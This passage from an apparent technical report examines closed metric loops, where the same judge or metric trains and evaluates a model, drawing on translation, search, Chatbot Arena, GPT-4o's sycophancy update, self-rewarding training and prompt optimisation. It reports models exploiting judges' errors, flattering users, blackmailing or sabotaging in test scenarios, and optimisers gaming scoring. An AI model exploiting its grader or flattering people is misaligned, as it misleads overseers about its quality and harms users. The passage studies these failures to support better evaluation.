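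The developer with 700 pairs finishes grading before training starts, so some of what happened under GRPO can't happen here. The judge can't reward an exploit that appears only after hundreds of steps, and a higher score from the judge can't cause one exploit to replace another halfway through a run.

A model may still learn exploits that are already present in the graded answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO doesn't depend on how a developer generated the responses. In Zhou's main experiment, the false-positive rate jumped between the first iteration and the next, so a single round of pairs from the starting model seems to have been enough to raise it. Pairs written by other models might have less effect if the model in training seldom makes the same errors.

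The part played by hard prompts should carry over as well. Suppose one answer in a pair shows a flawed pattern that the judge accepts with probability f, the other is an ordinary answer that it accepts with probability q, and the two verdicts are independent. The developer keeps the pair only if the verdicts differ. The flawed answer becomes the chosen one with probability f(1 − q) and the rejected one with probability (1 − f)q. With f at 60%, this gives:

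| Prompts | Ordinary answers accepted | Flawed answer chosen | Flawed answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 48% | 8% |
| Easy | 65% | 21% | 26% |

On hard prompts, the flawed answer is chosen six times as often as it is rejected, but on easy prompts the pairs train the model to avoid it. The switch happens at f = q, which is also where a pattern starts to gain under GRPO. The size of GRPO's advantage does not carry over to DPO, because DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

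A developer can check the pairs for known patterns before using them, by counting how often each pattern appears in the chosen and the rejected responses. Counting would not catch the fluent mistakes that Wang and Zhou observed, because telling whether a tidy solution should end in 31 or 41 requires doing the calculation.

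## When the score that trains a model also reports its progress

The judge that graded the developer's 700 pairs also supplied the evidence that training had worked, a rise in its average mark from 6.4 to 7.3. Each mark is the answer's quality plus the judge's error, so

rise in average mark = rise in average quality + rise in average error

Suppose a judge scores a new model variant 0.9 points higher than the old one. If the new variant has learned to write answers that the judge overrates by an extra 0.6 points, quality rose by only 0.3. Adding a second judge exposes only the errors that the two judges don't share. If both overrate the new answers equally, their scores rise by the same amount and seem to confirm the gain.

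A closed metric loop uses the same score, or a closely related one, to train or select a model and to measure its improvement.

### Metric interference

Machine translation is a good place to study the loop, because the field has many automatic metrics and a yearly competition with human ratings. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They write an ordinary evaluation as

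q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

where M is the metric, x the source text, h(x) the model's translation, r a human reference translation and q̂ the estimated quality. Some metrics do without the source or the reference. If a metric M′ has influenced the model's output, the evaluation becomes

q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or another metric with some of the same errors. When M′ is M, the metric scores an output that already depends on it.

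A metric M influences outputs directly when it is used to pick among finished ones, as in best-of-n sampling. Its influence is indirect when it affects the model's weights θ, so that the output becomes h(x; θ(M)). Filtering training data with a metric does this, as does training on preference pairs. Pombal and colleagues expected direct influence to distort evaluation more. They tested filtering and direct selection, but not preference training.

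For the filtering experiment, they drew 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by taking the examples that one of three metrics scored highest. They then fine-tuned a copy of a small Gemma model on each set and had it translate from English into Chinese. The three metrics are neural, meaning that they are language models trained to predict human ratings. The table adds chrF, which only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and which selected none of the data:

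| Training data selected by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

On each of the three metrics used to filter the data, the best score went to the model trained on data selected with that metric, so the filter that looks best depends on which of the three is used to compare them. Most of the improvement over random data is probably real, since it appeared on nearly all the metrics. The evidence is strongest for CometKiwi, because its model also came first on chrF and BLEU, which have the least in common with neural metrics.

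The metrics disagreed much more when one of them picked the output. Pombal and colleagues had Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, write 20 candidate translations of each text. They then used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate with the other candidates as stand-in references and keeps the one with the highest average. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token:

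| Metric used for selection | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Selecting by COMET, another neural metric, raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. Under a conversion that other researchers worked out for ordinary systems, a gain of that size means people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But chrF and BLEU each fell by about 4 points, and BLEURT fell slightly.

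The lower chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. But COMET and chrF usually move together. When Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, with no metric involved in either, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. With COMET selection, they did so for about 63%, and for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

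LLM judges produced the same pattern. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The score from a second LLM judge, InstructScore, rose slightly, which would have appeared to confirm the improvement to a developer using it to check Prometheus 2.

### Why a similar metric is a weak check

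Pombal and colleagues found that the common precaution of selecting with one metric and reporting another offers little protection when the two are related. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75, and selecting by BLEURT inflated COMET relative to chrF much as selecting by COMET did, though less strongly. English to Chinese was the only language pair on which selection improved the score on one neural metric but not on another.

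A comparison with human ratings showed a similar distortion. In data from the 2024 competition, COMET scores related to human scores differently for a system that had used COMET selection than for GPT-4, which had not. Comparing two different systems is less controlled than comparing two versions of the same model.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the precaution more directly. They drew 128 candidate translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Across 14 language pairs, selecting by MetricX also raised the average score on a separate metric, a version of xCOMET, from 82.3 to 85.5. Human ratings did not confirm this apparent improvement. Raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and their ratings showed that selecting with a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues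 suspect that the metrics favoured fluent but inaccurate translations. Selecting by the average rank across several metrics did produce significantly better translations. Earlier human studies had found a benefit from single metrics, so selecting with one can help, but automatic scores alone aren't enough to tell when it does.

The problem has affected the WMT competition's own rankings. In 2024, automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 with COMET selection first on all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first on all of them. The organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, but leaving out COMET did not prevent the problem. The following year's *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) opens with a warning that its ranking may favour systems that use quality metrics to select their outputs, and that human ratings will replace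 it.

Some researchers now report a wider range of scores. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with CometKiwi, evaluates them with five other metrics, and adds human ratings for one language pair. The human ratings are the most informative because some of the five metrics are neural and may share CometKiwi's errors.

### Correcting the score

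Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated metric. Their method, MintAdjust, trains a statistical model called a random forest on translations from a system that used no metric. The model learns to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. Its predictions replace the actual COMET scores for the system that did use COMET. For example, if ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics get a COMET score of 86, a translation selected by COMET also gets 86, even if its actual COMET score is 89.

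They tested the method on the 2024 competition by comparing its rankings with those of human raters. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and also takes account of how confident each ranking is:

| Score used for ranking | All systems | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

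Across all systems, the correction made almost no difference. It helped a little in comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, where a small inflation can change the ranking. The table is further evidence against simply switching metrics, because MetricX and xCOMET did no better than the COMET score they would have replaced. Other set-ups of MintAdjust did better, and the best reached 0.866 by learning from many systems and using only reference-based metrics. But Pombal and colleagues found this set-up by trying many combinations on the same test.

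MintAdjust does not use the inflated score, so it amounts to a weighted combination of the other metrics, with weights fitted to match COMET's normal behaviour. If those metrics share COMET's errors, the combination will have them too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that using many metrics reduces the bias. The developer must also know which metric interfered. All the evidence comes from one affected system, which had used direct selection, so it is unclear how well the method would work after preference training.

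### Preference pairs labelled by a metric

Other translation research on preference training has had mixed results. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) applied contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a close relative of DPO, to pairs labelled by xCOMET or CometKiwi. CPO raised the labelling metric more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translations did, but it lowered word- and character-overlap metrics. Direct selection showed the same pattern. When an overlap metric labelled the pairs instead, CPO lowered scores on all metrics.

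The paper that introduced the method, *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), reports more reassuring results. The researchers retrained a 13-billion-parameter model on pairs labelled only by a large version of CometKiwi or only by xCOMET. All the metrics they checked improved by similar amounts whichever metric supplied the labels. They concluded that it isn't easy to produce translations that a metric favours without really improving them. But CometKiwi and xCOMET are closely related, so they could agree either because the translations really improved or because the two metrics share errors.

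Human ratings can show whether training on a metric has improved a model or only raised its score. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) had annotators score 200 metric-labelled training samples without knowing the labels. They preferred the chosen translation in 112 cases and the rejected one in 66, with 22 ties, so they agreed with the metric's label in only 63% of the cases where they had a preference. Annotators also rated the trained model above the baseline on translations of 200 test passages. Because the raters had no part in the training, their ratings could show that training on a flawed metric had improved the model.

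### Judges as parts of a system

Research on search engines makes the same distinction between using a judge to build a system and using it to evaluate the result. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) examined the 60 best submissions to one track of TREC 2024, part of a long-running series of search system evaluations. Human assessors and an LLM judge called Umbrela had both labelled how relevant the retrieved passages were. Either set of labels can be used to calculate NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

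On the original submissions, Umbrela's labels and the human labels disagreed about which system was better for about 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then reordered every system's results according to Umbrela's labels. This also improved the results by the human labels, so the judge was a useful component. But when Umbrela's labels also scored the reordered results, disagreement with the human labels rose to 18% of pairs. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and was 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels, which suggests that they had almost no room for improvement, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels.

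This is an extreme case, because the same labels reordered the results and then scored them. Reordering also makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any imperfect evaluator to rank. That may explain part of the fall in tau, but not the near-perfect scores.

Dietz and colleagues compare the arrangement to evaluating BM25, a classic keyword-ranking formula, by assuming that its own top ten results are the relevant ones. BM25 would get a perfect score, which nobody would take seriously. The circularity is harder to notice with an LLM judge because its labels do agree with people's on systems that don't use the judge.

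A later post, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, describes how this could happen across a whole field. Researchers confirm that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The earlier confirmation doesn't apply to these new systems, but the leaderboard results still look good, which encourages more developers to do the same. The post recommends checking LLM judges in every cycle against fresh human judgments of the current systems, not giving them up as components or evaluators. Dietz and colleagues add that assessors need to judge without seeing an LLM's label, because those who see it first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong.

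Developers have trained reward models on human judgments for years, and a company with many users can turn their reactions into a reward. The post says that developers can build any automatic safeguard into a system but that human judgment always stays outside. The claim about human judgment is true only of judgments that people haven't made yet.

### User approval as both reward and test

OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose rewards included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update on a small number of users before the release and looked at the same kind of clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and how people used the model. The answers in this trial were new, but users of the same product were again judging whether they liked them. If users tend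 to like being agreed with, a more agreeable model does better on both the reward and the trial.

The resulting model flattered people, and OpenAI says that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People may like such an answer when they read it and still be worse off for it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

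The loop explains only part of the failure. None of OpenAI's offline evaluations measured sycophancy, and an independent grader that didn't measure it either would also have missed the problem. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI decided that the positive results of the user trial outweighed them.

The clicks' contribution to the model's behaviour is also uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The company published no experiment that separates their effects. It committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good.

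### Training for a leaderboard

A loop can also form through the questions. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a leaderboard. Companies can collect the questions sent to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of this data. Old questions help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

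To see how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures that differed in their share of arena data. They tested the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o comparing each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
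| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the gains are specific to the arena and may reflect overfitting. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and there is little reason to expect practice in answering chat users to help with them. The model may have become better at the kind of conversation arena users want. The arena data may also have contained better answers than the data it replaced. A second set of chat prompts from a different source, judged by people, would have been a better test of whether the improvement extended beyond the arena.

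LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment is not evidence about the real leaderboard. The researchers had cited a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the leaderboard. But that correlation describes existing models and may not hold for a model trained on similar data. One model in the previous section earned high Arena-Hard scores with deceptive refusals.

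The two sides also disagree about selection. Some companies tested many private versions of a model on the arena and published only the best, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard score then influences which model the company releases, even if it is never used in training. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena correctly points out that this difference is within the margin of error, but choosing the highest of many scores turns random error into an upward bias. The margins for those copies imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would appear about 20 points better than it is.

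LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would correspond to a standard error of about 5. It dismisses the paper's simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It also notes that the bias disappears as new votes come in, because those votes played no part in the selection. In response to the criticism, LMArena planned a new rule: if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because testing has helped the developer find a better model.

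Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model testing as a game between a developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator always tests the same published kinds of task, the developer has no incentive to improve on any others, even without seeing a single test question. Drawing the tasks at random from a hidden set gives the developer a reason to train more broadly, but every published result reveals something about that set. Suppose that each round tests k tasks and there are N tasks in total. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of how much each task matters, the loss to society from narrower training after t rounds is at most

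4B · kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. With 10 tasks per round out of 1,000, the limit is 0.36B after ten rounds. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula stops being informative after about 33 rounds. It still illustrates the evaluator's dilemma, because testing more tasks per round makes each score more reliable but gives away the hidden set sooner.

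### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic measured how training against a test affected behaviour outside that test. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and used an LLM judge to keep only responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Fine-tuning on responses written under additional instructions that led the model to discuss its values and ethics lowered it to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

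Training on scenarios similar to the test's nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the model itself has no decision to make. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, one twenty-eighth as much data, improved the model just as much on the original test. The model also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audits.

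The advice data may have carried over better partly because its responses were better, as well as because it was further from the test. A Claude model rewrote every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour more closely, but the test-like scenarios had no such step. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour on the original test was 19%. The audits are also automated and cover a limited range of failures.

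The problem in this experiment came from testing the model on the same kind of situation it was trained on, not from a shared grader as in the translation experiments. Replacing the judge would therefore not have exposed it, but the audits did because they covered other situations.

A perfect score on the same test can therefore mean different things for different models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, so Haiku's perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general than a later model's. The later models' scores are also imperfect evidence, because those models may have read about the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic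 published in 2025, after Haiku 4.5's pretraining.

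## What repeated rounds of grading, training and selection do

The developer with two versions of an assistant can repeat the process. The model from the first round and its predecessor both answer 1,000 new prompts, the judge grades the answers, and the developer trains a third variant on the new pairs. Some developers call this loop a data flywheel.

Fresh pairs are better at showing the model's current mistakes, because after a round of DPO the old pairs compare answers it may no longer give. For example, if the new variant calculates interest correctly but has started to leave out early-repayment fees, only its new answers can show this.

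The hazard is that the judge has to mark answers that look less and less like those on which the developer checked it, and that its errors accumulate. Usually the latest model also becomes the reference for the next round. With the same grader throughout, the best policy after k rounds is then

π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

This is the policy that a single round would give with β divided by k, so four rounds at a β of 0.1 can move the model as far as one round at 0.025. Suppose an opening compliment raises an answer's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 52.5%, a bias that few spot checks would detect. This bias corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1, so at a β of 0.1 each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 2.7. If 20% of answers initially open with a compliment, the share rises to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four rounds. If the developer instead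 started every round from the original model and kept it as the reference, the share would stay at 40% after the first round. Real training usually stops short of these optima.

### Arena Learning

An early example of a complete loop came from Microsoft. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, replaced the human voters of Chatbot Arena with a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and used its verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter model called WizardLM-β. Each of the three rounds went as follows:

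1. The current model and three rivals (Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5) answer the same prompts. The judge marks the answers from 1 to 10 in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.
2. Where the model loses clearly, supervised fine-tuning teaches it the winner's answer.
3. Battles on a second set of prompts supply preference pairs for DPO.
4. Battles on a third set supply pairs for a reward model, which then trains the policy through reinforcement learning.
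5. The resulting models enter WizardArena, a simulated leaderboard with 2,000 test prompts and the same judge. The best one starts the next round.

WizardArena reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated side should win about 64% of the time. The table compares them with three outside benchmarks:

| Model | WizardArena Elo | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MMLU |
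|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 871 | 5.2 | 8.2% | 54.4% |
| After round 1 | 1,214 | 19.8 | 25.1% | 61.5% |
| After round 2 | 1,246 | 26.3 | 29.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 3 | 1,274 | 31.5 | 34.2% | 65.7% |

The first round added 343 points, 246 of them from fine-tuning on the winners' answers, so the model was mostly learning to imitate much larger models. The later rounds added 32 and 28 points, which means each new model should beat its predecessor in only 54% or 55% of battles.

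The training data also changed from round to round. As the model lost fewer battles, the number of fine-tuning examples fell from 14,600 to 7,800, even though the team lowered the required margin of defeat from 3 points to 1. Their average difficulty rating rose from 5.8 to 7.4. In the DPO data, the share of chosen answers that the model had written itself grew from 6% to 14%. The last two changes bring the loop closer to the conditions in which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation, where prompts were hard and the model learned from its own accepted answers.

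Llama-3-70B-Instruct did nearly all the grading. It selected the answers the model was trained to imitate, labelled the pairs for DPO and the reward model, and produced the ranking used to pick each round's starting model. Luo and colleagues also used that ranking to compare margins for keeping an example. They removed training prompts that resembled the test prompts, which guards against memorised questions but doesn't prevent the model from learning to suit the judge's preferences.

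WizardArena's ranking had an average consistency of 98.79% with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. This figure combines a rank correlation with two measures based on confidence intervals. None of the eight versions of WizardLM-β in the ranking had a human rating, so the comparison covers only models that other developers had trained without WizardArena's judge. It doesn't show how well the judge agrees with human voters on models trained on its verdicts.

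Simulated ratings can rank models in the same order as human voters and still exaggerate progress. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct are 257 points apart in the human ratings and 501 points apart in the simulated ones. If WizardLM-β followed the same pattern, its total gain of 403 points would be about 200 points in the human ratings.

A good part of the improvement was real, however. Accuracy on MMLU, which has known answers, rose in every round, as did scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which use other judges. These results are evidence that the models improved, but they don't confirm the size of the Elo gains.

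### When the model is its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They reasoned that a frozen reward model limits what a policy can learn from it, whereas a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at judging when instructed to. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5, averaging three attempts. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process.

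Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its grades also agreed more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. Similarly, in Zhou's self-judging experiment on maths problems, the model accepted more of its own answers but did not produce more correct ones.

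The loop relied more on outside models than its name suggests. Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when training should stop, and GPT-4 judged the final results. The model's own average grade would have been a poor measure of progress because the grader changed every round, so a 4 from the third model might not mean the same as a 4 from the first. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

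One reason is that the two answers in a pair become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score all the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. As the model improved, even its worst answer to a prompt became fairly good.

DPO becomes less effective when the model's internal representations of the two answers in a preference pair are nearly the same, because the push towards one answer and the push away from the other nearly cancel. This can happen even when the labels are correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that self-training can make a model worse even when the reward is not at fault.

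Their remedy is to keep using the original model as a source of bad answers. Both models answer each prompt, and the lowest-scoring answer from either becomes the rejected one. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, for this method and three others. All started from the same model, which scored 6.0%:

| Training in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
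|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, both answers from the current model | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| DPO, rejected answers also from the original model | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| DPO, dataset answers over the model's own | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's best-rated answers | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

Ordinary self-rewarding training only slowed down here, although Wang and colleagues describe it as collapsing. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, a drop within the margin of error.

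Using the original model's answers as the rejected ones clearly helped, but it may also strengthen any habit the model has picked up during the loop, such as writing longer answers. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, the average answer grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters. With the full version of this remedy, which also takes its chosen answers from a temporarily trained "future" model, the average reached 2,063 characters after two rounds. Its lead was still 8 points after correcting for length, so longer answers alone don't explain it.

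Having the model judge its own outputs brought no special benefit. An outside judge with 6 billion parameters gave about the same results, and one with 13 billion gave clearly better ones.

### How accurate the grades have to be

The quality of the first grades can determine whether later rounds help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) added varying amounts of noise to the rewards that Llama-3.2-3B gave its own answers. With the most accurate rewards, both the answers and the rewards improved for one or two rounds before progress levelled off. When reward fidelity was between about 75 and 77, the rewards could still improve at first, but the answers stopped improving and sometimes got worse. At 72 or below, both declined in every round. A larger Llama model reached the transition at a different level of noise, so these thresholds can't be assumed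 to hold for other models.

Random label errors can have a similar effect when the judge is separate. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), three rounds of ordinary DPO with clean labels raised a model's win rate from 58.2% after the first round to 63.9% after the third. At a very high noise ratio of 0.7, it fell from 49.2% to 42.8%. If the ratio means the share of labels reversed, most of the labels were wrong and a decline is expected. A ratio of 0.3 is more relevant to practice. At that ratio, ordinary DPO reached 53.2%, while a version that merges models from earlier rounds to form the reference model reached 58.9%.

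### Refreshing the reward model and restarting the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when a developer retrains the reward model in every round. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that proxy.

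Over-optimisation became milder with each round. First-round policies had negative gold scores once they moved more than about 200 nats from the starting point. When training restarted from the original supervised model in every round, fourth-round policies still had positive gold scores at that distance. The new proxies had been trained on the kind of answers that earlier policies used to exploit earlier proxies, so the same exploits raised scores less. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

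Three choices affected the results:

- **Preference data.** Training the proxy on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the latest pairs or a fixed-size sample of them all. By the fourth round, pooling also gave the proxy four times as much data, so its advantage comes at least partly from quantity.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.
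- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the original supervised model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise in which each round starts from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Starting from the final weights alone probably works badly partly because a policy loses variety during long optimisation. If it has almost stopped writing plain answers, even a better reward model has few of them to reward.

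These experiments are close to a best case for refreshing, because the gold model that labelled the new pairs also defined true quality. Every round therefore added correct information about the policy's latest exploits. A developer who asks the same LLM judge to label fresh pairs gets new answers graded by the same standard, so a new reward model will reproduce the judge's blind spots. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, fresh pairs labelled by an LLM judge did not stop the gold rating from falling.

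Repeated rounds may also fail to converge. A reward model is stable if a developer can train a policy against it, collect new answers, retrain the reward model on them and get the same reward model back. One set of conditions that guarantees convergence to a stable reward model requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in rewards can make quite different behaviour optimal.

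### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

Choosing checkpoints by their scores can inflate the measured score even if no score enters the training data. Suppose that a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and measures each with a standard error of 1 point, which takes about 2,100 questions. The highest of 20 standard normal draws is 1.87 on average, so the best checkpoint will score about 71.9% although it is no better than the others. Picking the best of many private versions on Chatbot Arena produces the same upward bias, and retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions would remove it.

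The example assumes independent errors. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, part of the error shifts all their scores together and doesn't affect which checkpoint is chosen, so the inflation is smaller. If the checkpoints really differ, part of the gain is real, as in the best-of-16 example.

Over several rounds, the inflation can look like steady progress. Suppose the developer re-measures the current model at the start of each round, trains 20 candidates, and reports how far the best one scores above that measurement. Four rounds would then appear to add 7.5 points even if training changed nothing.

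Using more questions reduces this random part, but not a judge's bias towards some checkpoints. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists checkpoint selection among the ways information from held-out data reaches a model. The model isn't trained on the test questions, but the scores on them determine which version is kept.

### Rewriting prompts by score

A developer can also have another language model rewrite the assistant's instructions, without changing the weights, and keep whichever version scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports the results of running such loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

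In one case, the assistant had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewritten prompt told the assistant to begin every explanation with standard phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

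Other failures came from the software around the judge. One loop was meant to improve the prompt for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the rating model produced text that the evaluation program couldn't read, so the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Human ratings tended to be near the middle of the scale, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

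In a third case, a software fault had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The assistant correctly reported the omission and lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the assistant's prompt. In an ordinary evaluation, the faulty label would have taken one point off one test case, but here it removed correct guidance that applied to every later contract.

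Tuning a judge's prompt carries the same risk. One version agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. This implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. The reference ratings for those 39 came from a model calibrated against people, not directly from people, which may explain part of the difference.

Wahi collected these examples from production systems, mostly with fewer than 20 test cases and a single run for each result. The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

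Prompts are easier to inspect than weights because anyone can read what has changed, but a small edit can still have a large effect. If a judge's error always lies within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d nats from the original behaviour can raise the average overrating by at most M√(d/2). For errors between −1 and +1 mark, half a nat allows a rise of up to 1 mark. The number of edited words gives no such limit, because one new instruction can change every answer.

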